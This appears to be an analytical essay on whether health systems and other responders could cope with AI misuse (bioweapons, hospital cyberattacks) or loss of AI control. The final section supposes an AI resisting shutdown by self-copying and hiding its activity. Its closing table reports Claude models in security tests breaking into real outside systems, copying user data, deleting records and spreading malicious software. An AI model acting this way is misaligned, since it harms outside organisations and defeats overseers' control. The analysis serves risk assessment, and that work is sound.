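The factor c is the chance that a catastrophe occurs, g is the chance that it then becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. The probability of extinction is their product, so if c is 10 per cent, g is 20 per cent and e is 5 per cent, it is 0.1 per cent. Halving any one factor reduces this to 0.05 per cent. Prevention therefore has no special status in the calculation, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend asking which factor people can halve the most times with the money they have.

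They expect the answer to change as spending rises. The cheapest improvements to any layer come first, so after a while the next dollar does more good in another layer. With a large enough budget, it is usually best to spend a substantial amount on all three. This goes against the medical argument, which puts nearly everything into prevention.

The medical argument can still hold despite this objection if response is hopeless. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that a factor close to 100 per cent may be extremely hard to halve. In their example, once a large asteroid hits, the catastrophe is almost certain to become global, and people can do little to stop that. They advise against spending on "futile responses" in such a case. Doctors who believe care after a nuclear war would be futile are making the same kind of claim about g.

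Even for the asteroid, though, they recommend spending on both prevention (finding and deflecting asteroids) and resilience (securing food production). To conclude from "response is futile" that "only prevention will work", one must also show that resilience is futile. The nuclear campaign has not shown this for famine in countries that aren't bombed, where stored food might keep many people alive.

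How much a response can do depends heavily on how fast the catastrophe grows. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues contrast an asteroid strike, which does global damage at once, with an epidemic, which spreads from person to person and so gives health workers many chances to slow it. Nuclear war lies between the two. A few people in a chain of command can start it, and it can then grow enormously in very few steps. That leaves few chances to intervene, although blocking even one step would help a great deal.

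They also classify an AI scenario in which a system unexpectedly improves itself and kills people to stop them interfering with its goals. If the improvement came in a single jump, the catastrophe would grow as a nuclear war does. The catastrophe could also spread in many rapid steps, more like a very fast epidemic. People might then have time to respond, which would weaken the comparison with nuclear war.

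Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that the model ignores how one layer can affect another. For example, travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow both the spread of disease and research on a cure. The expected-loss formula has the same weakness, because it treats p and r as independent when preparation could conceivably raise p.

### Too many patients, no hospitals, no survivors

People who say that nobody could repair the damage from a catastrophe may mean any of three things, and each affects premise 2 differently.

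They may mean that there would be too many patients. The treatment works, but doctors don't have enough of it, as with the burn beds after a single bomb on Detroit. More staff, bigger stockpiles and outside help all raise r, and premise 2 is true only if the shortage is too large or too expensive to close. This kind of failure is the easiest to measure and often the easiest to reduce.

They may mean that no health system would be left to treat people. Extra hospital beds in a city are useless if the same event destroys them, so this kind of failure supports premise 2 more strongly. It still leaves some options, such as keeping supplies outside cities or protecting a hospital's power. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend ensuring that the catastrophe can't disable the response to it, and warn against storing the plan for a power cut on a computer.

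Or they may mean that nobody would survive, so treatment would have failed by definition. But extinction is the end of a process that people might interrupt earlier. A disease that would eventually kill everyone first has to reach everyone, including submarine crews and isolated peoples. The fact that nobody can treat an extinct species doesn't show whether doctors could have stopped the epidemic in its second week.

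The Boston papers combined the first two meanings, while warnings about AI often rely on the third.

A harm can also be untreatable but reversible. Doctors could not treat most of the wounded in Hiroshima in 1945, but people rebuilt the city. Bostrom calls a disaster "endurable" if its victims can recover from it or cope with it, and "terminal" if it destroys or permanently cripples them. He says a nuclear war between India and Pakistan might be terminal for the cities hit but would be endurable for humanity.

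Harm can also be irreversible when there are no patients, for example if an AI system took permanent control of human affairs without injuring anyone. Bostrom's definition of an existential risk includes anything that would permanently and drastically limit what humanity could become, even if people survived. Medical evidence has no bearing on how likely such a takeover is, or on whether anyone could undo it.

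### Is extinction a special case?

Many warnings about AI mention extinction, and some people think that the possibility of extinction changes the calculation completely. In *How Might Health Care Think About the Ethics of Human Extinction?*, Kellis and Torres (2025) use a thought experiment with two worlds. World A has 11 billion people and World B has 10 billion. The same catastrophe kills 10 billion people in each, leaving a billion survivors in World A and none in World B. Is the catastrophe worse in World B?

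On what Kellis and Torres call the equivalence view, World B is no worse. Extinction is bad because of the suffering and death of the people who go through it, and those are the same in both worlds. Once everyone has died, nobody is left to be harmed by humanity's absence. On the further-loss view, World B is much worse because it also loses everyone who might have lived later and everything they might have done. Since humanity could last for millions of years, some supporters of this view think the future loss far outweighs the 10 billion deaths.

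The dispute is about L in the expected-loss formula. Supporters of the equivalence view count the people who die, while supporters of the further-loss view add an enormous number for the lost future and may want society to spend far more on survival. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested 1 per cent of the world's economic output, which Kellis and Torres put at about $1 trillion for 2023. But a larger L strengthens the case for prevention and response equally, so it doesn't by itself support the medical argument for putting prevention first.

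The further-loss view may even support some preparations that look pointless to a doctor counting deaths. Suppose a shelter saves 10,000 people and the rest of the world's 8 billion die. The shelter would avert about one in 800,000 deaths, which is negligible by any medical standard. But if the survivors could rebuild civilisation, it would have saved most of what matters on the further-loss view. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss such shelters as a form of resilience, though they also cite an argument that new ones would add little, because submarine crews and isolated peoples might survive anyway.

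Doctors can act without first settling whether humanity's absence would be bad in itself. Kellis and Torres are not convinced that it would be, but they still think health professionals should do more to prevent and respond to catastrophes that could cause extinction, because such a catastrophe would probably kill billions of people painfully.

Bostrom gives a different reason for treating extinction as special, which doesn't depend on the value of future people. Societies have usually learned to manage dangers by trial and error. Engineers studied collapsed bridges and built better ones, and surgeons learned to treat burns on burned patients. With extinction, Bostrom writes, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." He concludes that people must foresee the danger, act before it arrives, and accept the sacrifices this requires.

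This is a strong argument against waiting to see what happens, but a weaker one for prevention over preparation, because a government that builds shelters or stores food is also acting in advance. The lack of experience also makes premise 3 harder to support. If people cannot learn from the catastrophe itself, they cannot check directly whether a preventive measure works against it. They have to rely on near misses and smaller events, as astronomers use small meteor impacts to help estimate the chance of a large one. The argument also applies only to harms that nobody could recover from, since the survivors of a catastrophe that killed a million people could learn a great deal from it.

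### How to test the comparison with AI

Doctors who compare AI with nuclear war are arguing by analogy, and counting similarities is a poor way to judge such arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of Thomas Reid, who suggested in 1785 that other planets might have living creatures because, like Earth, they orbit the sun, turn on an axis and, in some cases, have moons. Similarly, scientists invented both AI and nuclear weapons, governments compete over both, and some of the inventors later issued warnings, but these similarities have no bearing on whether hospitals could cope.

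The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed stricter requirements in 1966. The two cases must share observable features, those features must be causally connected to the conclusion in the first case, and the second case must not be known to lack anything essential to that connection. Critics object that what counts as essential depends on the purpose of the analogy. In 2010, Paul Bartha addressed this by first explaining exactly why the conclusion holds in the original case, then checking whether the same explanation could hold in the new one. On his account, a difference between the cases defeats the analogy only if it prevents the explanation from applying to the new case.

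Medical care would fail after a nuclear attack because the bombs would both overwhelm and destroy it. AI has no blast radius, but that difference does not weaken the argument if an AI catastrophe would overwhelm care in some other way. The argument would be much weaker if health workers could vaccinate most people in time, or if engineers could shut down a dangerous system before it had hurt many people.

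A good analogy may also prove less than its supporters hope. In the 1930s the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new drug, meperidine, made mice curl their tails into an S, which researchers had seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might relieve pain as morphine does. Tests on animals and then on people confirmed this, but the curled tails alone would not have justified giving the drug to patients. Similarly, the comparison between AI and nuclear war is a good reason to investigate whether medicine would fail in an AI catastrophe, but that work still has to be done.

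The medical argument carries over only if all of the following are true of AI. Which ones are true may differ between misuse and loss of control.

- **Care would fail.** Existing response capacity would avert only a negligible part of the harm, and someone can explain how the failure would happen.
- **Extra response would achieve little for its cost.** This has to include technical measures, such as shutting down or isolating an AI system, as well as medical ones.
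- **Prevention would work.** People know of measures that would lower the probability, and can get governments and companies to adopt them.
- **Preparation would not change the comparison.** If preparing for a catastrophe made it more likely, response would be worth less than the formula suggests. If preparing discouraged attackers, it would be worth more.
- **Doctors can support the case.** They have evidence for the medical premises, and good reason to speak about the others.

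## Could health systems cope if people misused AI to cause mass harm?

Someone who misused AI to cause mass harm would probably release a disease they had made or altered, or attack the computers of hospitals and the services hospitals depend on. Health workers have recently lived through similar events, a pandemic and several cyberattacks that shut down hospital computers, so their experience helps to test the claim that care would fail.

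### How much AI helps with dangerous biology

The largest public trial took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Each person attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading AI models of the time, with some safety filters switched off. Everyone had up to 39 four-hour sessions, a fully equipped laboratory and no teacher.

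Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) finished the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A larger share of people with AI succeeded at growing human cells (69 per cent, compared with 55 per cent without it). Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

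The trial could easily have missed a real effect, because so few people succeeded. It had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Forecasters had overestimated both the beginners and the AI, expecting 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the internet group to finish the central tasks.

AI helps beginners much more when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised beginners' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. On a test of practical virology questions, they scored 28 per cent with AI and 5 per cent without it.

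One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work requires manual skill, which no chatbot can supply. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, read participants' chats and laboratory notebooks and found another explanation, which is that some people had used the wrong DNA or the wrong method. In one task, 56 people in the AI group appeared to have chosen the right DNA, but only 12 (21 per cent) assembled it correctly. The notebooks showed that only 29 of the 56 had used a combination of DNA and method that could have worked, so the success rate for the hands-on work may have been as high as 41 per cent.

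Bad advice from the AI therefore explains some of the failures, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The 41 per cent is an upper estimate, because people who chose the wrong DNA might also have been worse at the laboratory work. But the 2025 null result is a poor guide to what a beginner could do with models from late 2026. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that the simplest kinds of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience gives little protection.

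Developers now treat their best models as dangerous in this respect. Anthropic uses two thresholds, and a model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. The higher one concerns new weapons, and whether a model could replace or greatly speed up expert researchers. In September 2026 Anthropic treated its Claude Mythos 5.1 model as past the lower threshold but not the higher. The model scored 0.58 on the virology test, compared with an average of 0.22 for human experts. Specialists who tried to plan attacks with it gave it a median of 2 out of 4 for usefulness in biology, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. It also made errors of scale and guessed at figures. Knowledgeable users tended to catch these mistakes, while others carried them forward.

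The rating didn't change with the next model, Mythos 5.2, in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that no team in its planning exercise had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. He agrees with the rating but complains that nobody outside the company knows what score would change it. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the September decision, asked for new tests and independent risk assessments. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company gives the general public Fable, a version with stronger biology and cyber safeguards, and approved organisations can apply for Mythos. OpenAI has used a similar precaution since July 2025, when it began treating its ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology.

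The worrying users may be trained scientists rather than beginners. In September 2026 Anthropic blocked scientists who had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Gounder (2026) counts five such cases in *Anthropic report*. Much legitimate research could also support weapons development, so the cases don't establish that anyone was building a weapon, but they suggest that trials should test trained biologists as well as undergraduates.

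All this evidence concerns p, the likelihood of an attack in the expected-loss formula. Even a large effect on beginners might raise p less than people would guess. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future trial in which AI made beginners five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Whether doctors could help the victims is a separate question that depends mainly on the disease and the health system.

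### Why an epidemic leaves time to respond

A missile launched from Russia reaches the United States in about half an hour, and nearly all its victims are injured within minutes of the explosion. In an epidemic, most of the eventual victims are healthy when doctors notice the first cases, so health workers can still protect them.

Suppose doctors detect a new disease when 1,000 people have it, and a vaccine is ready 100 days later. The table shows how many people would have caught it by then if the number of infections doubled at a steady rate. Real epidemics slow down as fewer uninfected people remain, so the first row overstates the number of infections.

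| Infections double every | Doublings in 100 days | Infections after 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 20 | about 1 billion |
| 7 days | 14 | about 20 million |
| 10 days | 10 | about 1 million |
| 20 days | 5 | about 32,000 |

In the worst row, even a very fast vaccine arrives too late for most people. But masks, isolation and closing crowded places can lengthen the doubling time, and lengthening it from 5 days to 10 cuts the total about a thousandfold. Earlier detection also helps, since finding the outbreak at 125 infections instead of 1,000 removes three doublings and cuts every figure in the last column to an eighth.

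For some diseases, these measures are enough without a vaccine or a specific drug. The SARS outbreak of 2003 infected about 8,100 people in around 30 countries and killed 774. Health workers ended it within months by finding patients, isolating them and tracing their contacts. SARS was easier to contain than Covid-19 because people usually spread it only once they were clearly ill.

An attacker could remove part of this advantage by infecting many people at the start, which would skip the slow early doublings. Surveillance would then matter more. Hospitals usually notice a new disease only when several patients have puzzling symptoms, as happened in Wuhan in December 2019. Some laboratories now read all the genetic material in sewage, including aircraft waste water, to look for unfamiliar pathogens before anyone reports an illness. Such programmes still cover few places, and a sample from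 one city can easily miss an outbreak in another.

### What the Covid-19 vaccines achieved

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. British regulators authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, 326 days later. Earlier vaccines against new diseases had all taken at least several years.

In a modelling study in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases*, Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated that COVID-19 vaccines prevented 19.8 million of the 31.4 million deaths that would otherwise have occurred in their first year of use, or 63 per cent. By contrast, campaigners against nuclear war argue that medical care would prevent almost none of the deaths it caused.

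Ioannidis and colleagues (2025), in *JAMA Health Forum*, made a much lower estimate, that vaccines averted about 2.5 million deaths between 2020 and 2024, partly because they assumed that the infection was less deadly. Even that would be a substantial number. Both figures leave out everything doctors did besides vaccinating. In June 2020, three months after it began recruiting patients, the British RECOVERY trial showed that a cheap steroid, dexamethasone, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third.

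The benefit was spread very unevenly. Watson and colleagues calculated that vaccines would have prevented more than twice as many deaths in low-income countries in 2021 if each country had vaccinated 40 per cent of its people, as the WHO had asked. The vaccines existed, but these countries lacked doses and the means to deliver them.

### The 100 Days Mission

In 2021 the G7 countries backed a plan to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat. Barnsley and colleagues (2024), in *The Lancet Global Health*, estimated that Covid-19 vaccines delivered on that timetable would have prevented a further 8.3 million deaths.

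Designing the vaccine would take very little of the 100 days. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within two days of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence. Testing, manufacturing and regulatory approval took the other eleven months. Most of the possible time savings therefore come from work done before an outbreak, such as developing and testing a prototype vaccine for each family of viruses.

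Uganda's experience with Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola, shows how much that preparation matters. In 2022, the first doses of a trial vaccine arrived 79 days after the government declared an outbreak, too late to test it because there were no new cases. When the next outbreak came in January 2025, doses were already in the country, and a trial began four days after the declaration.

The mission has not yet been achieved, and political support for it has weakened. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines are of this type. WHO member states adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 but left the rules on sharing pathogens and vaccines for further negotiation. The United States left the WHO in January 2026. Work on tests and antiviral drugs lags behind work on vaccines.

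Stockpiles are just as uneven. The United States keeps enough smallpox vaccine for everyone in the country, because planners have worried about that disease for decades. But in March 2020 its national stockpile held only about 1 per cent of the 3.5 billion protective masks that officials thought the country would need in a year of severe pandemic. Masks work against almost any airborne pathogen, including a new one, while a stockpiled vaccine helps only if planners have guessed the disease correctly.

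A rough calculation suggests that more preparation would be good value. In 2021 an expert panel set up by the G20 asked for an extra $15 billion a year in international funding for pandemic preparedness. Marani and colleagues (*PNAS*, 2021) put the chance of a pandemic like Covid-19 at about 2 per cent a year. If the money made it possible to deliver vaccines in 100 days, and this saved 8.3 million lives in such a pandemic, it would save an expected 166,000 lives a year, at roughly $90,000 each. US government agencies commonly accept a cost of around $10 million to prevent one death. It is optimistic to assume that $15 billion would be enough to meet the 100-day target, but even if the cost per life saved were fifty times higher, it would still be below $10 million.

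Those lives are worth saving whether or not anyone misuses AI, since the 2 per cent figure comes from the history of natural epidemics. Extra response capacity would therefore help a lot against a deliberate epidemic roughly as bad as Covid-19.

### Does AI help the defenders as much?

AI already contributes to vaccines and drugs. Researchers at the University of Cambridge used it to design a vaccine against many coronaviruses at once. *Researchers Are Using AI to Create Vaccines—and It's Working* (Cara, 2026) reports that the vaccine passed its first human trial in 2026, appearing safe and producing an immune response to several of the viruses. A trial this early doesn't show whether a vaccine prevents disease. But a vaccine that covers a whole family of viruses could be stockpiled before an outbreak, which would save far more time than designing one faster after the outbreak begins.

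An AI model called Evo 2 has also designed viruses that kill *E. coli* bacteria. Kovac explains in *AI just created a virus not found in nature and scientists* that these viruses might treat antibiotic-resistant infections, although some scientists worry that others could misuse the technique.

In one of Anthropic's September tests, five biologists, each working with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered fungus. Anthropic reports that graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, and that seven of the nine participants rated the task impossible without the AI model. If these results held in a real emergency, governments would have far more people who could work on a countermeasure.

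Attackers gain from AI faster than defenders do, though, because they need only one method that works and don't have to prove that it is safe. Defenders have to test a vaccine on thousands of people, then make and deliver billions of doses. AI could shorten the search for an existing drug that works, which doctors could prescribe almost at once. It helps less with filling vials or persuading people to get vaccinated.

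### A disease much worse than Covid-19

Covid-19 killed well under 2 per cent of the people it infected, and health workers mostly kept coming to work. A disease that killed a third of its victims could damage the health system as well as overload it. In the Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in 2013, Liberia lost about 8 per cent of its doctors, nurses and midwives. That is a much smaller share than the nine in ten health workers killed or injured at Hiroshima, but Liberia had very few doctors to begin with, and many clinics closed.

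*Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal et al., 2023) describes two ways in which a deliberate pandemic could outpace the response. In a "wildfire" pandemic, the disease spreads so fast and kills so many that the people who run power stations, water works and food deliveries stay at home. People then die from lack of food and clean water as well as from the infection. In a "stealth" pandemic, the disease spreads for years before it makes anyone seriously ill, as HIV did, so a large part of the population is infected before doctors know the disease exists.

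The harm from either a wildfire or a stealth pandemic could still be treated if governments prepare for it. For a wildfire pandemic, the most valuable equipment is protection good enough to keep essential workers on the job. Reusable masks that seal against the face don't have to be designed for a particular disease, and they cost roughly $30 each, so supplying 50 million people would cost about $1.5 billion. Stealth pandemics call for sewage monitoring and drugs that work after infection. For HIV, such drugs took about fifteen years to become effective.

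Good care can also lower the death rate of a very lethal disease. Past outbreaks of Marburg virus, another relative of Ebola, have killed about half of the patients on average. When it reached Rwanda in September 2024, doctors used intensive care, antiviral drugs and antibody treatment, and health workers began receiving a trial vaccine within about ten days. Of the 66 patients, 15 (23 per cent) died. Most of the patients were health workers, and many were fairly young, which probably helped. It would be far harder to provide intensive care to millions of patients.

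Extra hospital beds would help little in the worst pandemics, because no country could build enough of them. Masks, surveillance and vaccines would still help a lot, provided governments paid for them beforehand. If governments waited until the outbreak, many of the workers who make and deliver these things might already be sick or at home.

### Mirror bacteria

The strongest argument that a biological harm could be beyond treatment comes from *Confronting risks of mirror life*, a warning that Adamala and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2024. Its 38 authors included immunologists, ecologists and some of the researchers who had hoped to build mirror organisms.

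Many biological molecules have left-handed and right-handed forms that are mirror images. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, while DNA is right-handed. In a mirror bacterium, all these molecules would have the opposite handedness. Nobody has made one, and in 2024 Adamala and colleagues thought one was probably at least a decade away and would require large investments.

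Adamala and colleagues are concerned that mirror bacteria could evade defences that depend on the shape of molecules. Human immune cells recognise bacteria partly by shape, and use enzymes to cut up bacterial proteins, which triggers the production of antibodies. These enzymes fit natural proteins and would mostly fail on mirrored ones. Infected people might therefore respond as patients with severe immune deficiencies do to ordinary bacteria. Animals and plants would have the same difficulty. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might not be able to digest it. The group could not rule out "pervasive lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species".

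Doctors would have some treatments. A few antibiotics have no handedness, so they might work unchanged, and chemists could make mirror-image versions of others. But patients who recovered would still be exposed to the bacteria in soil, dust and water. Nobody could give antibiotics to every wild animal, forest and field, and the loss of crops and livestock would cause famine. Care would fail because the source of infection would be permanent, which is a problem the Boston doctors never considered.

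Several of these steps are untested. Researchers can't study a mirror bacterium's behaviour without making one, and it might grow poorly because much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness. But according to the technical report that accompanied the warning, some ordinary bacteria already live on simple nutrients that have no handedness. That makes survival in the wild plausible, but doesn't establish how fast the organism would spread.

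At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, scientists broadly accepted the warning and agreed that nobody should build a mirror cell. They disagreed about how much of the research that could lead to one should stop, because mirror-image molecules on their own could make useful drugs that last longer in the body. The same year, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror life.

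AI matters here mainly because it could make expert teams faster. A beginner with a chatbot cannot build a mirror bacterium, so the relevant threshold is Anthropic's higher one, which its models have not crossed. If AI greatly sped up this kind of biology, the estimate of a decade would be too long, though nobody has measured by how much.

Extra medical capacity would help very little against mirror bacteria once they had spread widely. Stored food and sealed buildings might keep a small number of people alive. Misusing mirror bacteria fits the medical argument better than any other kind of biological misuse considered here. Unlike nuclear weapons, mirror bacteria do not exist yet, which is encouraging.

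### What happens when hospitals lose their computers

Cyberattacks on hospitals are common enough that researchers have measured the damage. Three of the best-documented attacks used ransomware, software that locks an organisation's files until the organisation pays. WannaCry spread around the world in May 2017 and disrupted about a third of the trusts that run hospitals and other services in England's National Health Service (NHS). The attack on Change Healthcare in February 2024 stopped a company that handled payments and prescriptions for much of the United States. In June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, which runs blood tests for several large London hospitals.

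| Attack | Time to recover | Cost | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, 2017 | about a week | £92 million (government estimate) | about 19,000 appointments cancelled |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | weeks for most services, about nine months for some | about $3.1 billion in 2024 (to its owner) | 74 per cent of hospitals surveyed reported effects on care |
| Synnovis, 2024 | several months | about £33 million (to Synnovis) | over 10,000 outpatient appointments and 1,710 operations postponed |

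Ghafur and colleagues (2019), in *npj Digital Medicine*, found 6 per cent fewer admissions per day at the hospitals that WannaCry infected, but no rise in deaths. The attack ended quickly because a researcher found a way on the first day to stop the software from spreading.

The Synnovis attack did more harm. Without its computers, the laboratory was slow to match blood to patients. Hospitals therefore used more type O blood, which most patients can safely receive, and the NHS appealed for donors. The *Health Service Journal* later reported about 170 cases in which patient care suffered. In June 2025 King's College Hospital confirmed that one patient had died unexpectedly during the attack, and that a long wait for a blood test result was among the contributing factors.

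Ransomware has probably killed more people than these cases suggest. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2023) compared American hospitals before and during attacks. They estimated that the death rate among Medicare patients already in hospital rose from about 3 in 100 to 4 in 100, and that attacks between 2016 and 2021 killed 42 to 67 of these patients. Medicare mainly covers people over 65, so the true total is higher. Patient numbers fell by about a fifth in the first week of an attack and recovered within about three weeks.

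These deaths matter, but the pattern is almost the opposite of the Boston calculation. The attack injures nobody directly, and the doctors, nurses and beds are still there. Staff can write on paper, carry test results by hand and send the sickest patients elsewhere.

Sending patients elsewhere works only if nearby hospitals have room. In May 2021, ransomware disrupted a group of hospitals in San Diego for about four weeks. Dameff and colleagues (2023), in *JAMA Network Open*, studied two unaffected emergency departments nearby. Ambulance arrivals there rose by 35 per cent, and the number of patients who left before seeing a doctor more than doubled. If the attackers had hit every hospital in the region, those patients would have had no unaffected hospital nearby.

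An accident has already disabled computers at many hospitals on the same day. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers around the world. Tully and colleagues (2025), also in *JAMA Network Open*, found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they could check. More than half of the affected services were working again within six hours. A very wide outage can therefore be short, although a criminal would not have published repair instructions as CrowdStrike did.

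### What AI adds to cyberattacks

Criminals and governments were already using AI to attack organisations in 2025. In August, Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its programming tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, and demand money from them. In November, it attributed a spying campaign against about thirty targets to a Chinese state-sponsored group and reported that AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

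The models of 2026 are much more capable. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. By OpenAI's definition, a model at this level can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, if it has the right tools and access.

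OpenAI has strengthened the model's safeguards against such use, so this measures what the model could do, not what criminals have done with it. It still matters for hospitals, which often run old software and are rarely as well protected as the systems in OpenAI's definition. AI could let a small group attack hundreds of hospitals in the time it once took to attack one, which would increase both the number of attacks and the chance that many happen at once.

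How long each hospital stays offline depends mainly on whether it has clean copies of its data and enough people to rebuild its systems. If attackers can't reach those copies over the network, the hospital can recover from an AI-assisted attack much as it would from any other. The AI models that help attackers can also find flaws for hospitals to fix before anyone exploits them. But hospitals benefit only if they install the fixes, and WannaCry exploited a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier.

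Extra response capacity would help a lot against attacks on hospitals alone, and some of it is cheap. Staff need to practise working on paper, laboratories need agreements to take each other's samples, and hospitals need to test whether they can restore their data. National planners would also have to identify shared suppliers such as Change Healthcare, because losing one affects thousands of hospitals that were not themselves attacked.

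### When an outage could become a catastrophe

A cyberattack would come closer to leaving hospitals unable to treat its victims if it cut off electricity, water and supplies over a wide area for months. Hospital generators usually have fuel for a few days. Without deliveries, ventilators, refrigerators, lifts and operating lights would then stop working. If the town's water pumps also stopped, the hospital would have no water for dialysis or cleaning, and its patients would have none at home.

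Hurricane Maria caused a similar failure in Puerto Rico in September 2017. It destroyed most of the electricity grid, and the last customers waited about eleven months for power. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths in the first six months, or about one for every 1,100 people. At the same rate, a failure across the whole United States would kill about 300,000 people. Ships and aircraft brought Puerto Rico fuel, water and engineers from places that still had electricity. A whole country without power would get much less outside help, so its death rate would probably be higher.

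Past cyberattacks on electricity have been far less severe. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers drove to the substations, switched the equipment back on by hand and restored supplies within hours. They could do so because the equipment was undamaged and still had manual controls.

Recovery would take much longer if an attack physically destroyed equipment across a whole grid. Manufacturers often need two years or more to deliver a large transformer, and they could not supply hundreds at once. The outage could also slow repairs, because the factories, ports and telephone networks needed for them all use electricity. No cyberattack has caused damage close to this scale, and whether AI would make it feasible is unknown. A model that can break into a control system still has to get past mechanical safety devices that may not be connected to a computer.

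In such a crisis, extra medical capacity alone would help little, because surgeons can't work without light, clean water or anaesthetics. Spare transformers, manual controls, stored fuel and local water pumps would help a great deal, since they determine whether the failure lasts three days or a year. Doctors would therefore be wrong to conclude that only preventing the attack would help, even though they could not resolve the crisis through treatment.

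The worst combination would be an epidemic and a cyberattack together. Ireland had a mild version in May 2021, when ransomware forced its national health service to shut down all its computer systems during the Covid-19 pandemic. Hospitals cancelled many appointments and full recovery took about four months, but vaccination continued throughout. Covid-19 infections were fairly low at the time, and the electricity stayed on. An epidemic at its peak, with no power for vaccine refrigerators, would be harder to handle. Backup power for those refrigerators and paper lists of people due for a dose would be worth having for either an epidemic or a cyberattack.

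## If an AI system escaped human control, could the damage be stopped or undone?

After a loss of control, engineers, network operators and governments would do most of the work that corresponds to medical treatment. They would have to shut the AI system down, cut off the networks it was using, restore the services it had damaged, and take back any authority it had gained over money, machines or decisions. Doctors would treat anyone who was hurt, for instance when a hospital lost power, but they couldn't remove the cause.

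The failure of medicine therefore proves less about AI than about nuclear war. A nuclear explosion is over in seconds and leaves behind huge numbers of injured people, whom only medical care could save. An AI system out of control would go on acting until someone stopped it. An engineer might be able to end the danger in a minute by cutting a data centre's power, even if surgeons could do nothing. The first premise of the medical argument, that medical care would avert almost none of the harm, could then be true even if the second, that extra response would achieve little, is false.

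A continuing cause is harder to treat in one respect, though, because unlike a burn, it may react to the treatment. A capable AI system might respond to an attempted shutdown by copying itself to other computers or hiding its activity, much as bacteria evolve resistance to an antibiotic, but perhaps within minutes.

### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

The real cases so far have been mild. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into the computers of outside organisations. All four happened during "capture the flag" exercises, which are standard security tests in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve hidden text. Each model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the contractor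 that built the exercises. The models ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in the public versions, as is normal in such tests.

| Model | What it did | Time before Anthropic noticed | Known repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task | About seven months (January to August) | Anthropic notified the victims |
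| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Under four months (April at the earliest, to July) | Anthropic notified the company |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Under four months | An automatic check removed the software after about an hour, and Anthropic notified the company |
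| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Under four months | The model stopped by itself, and Anthropic notified the company |

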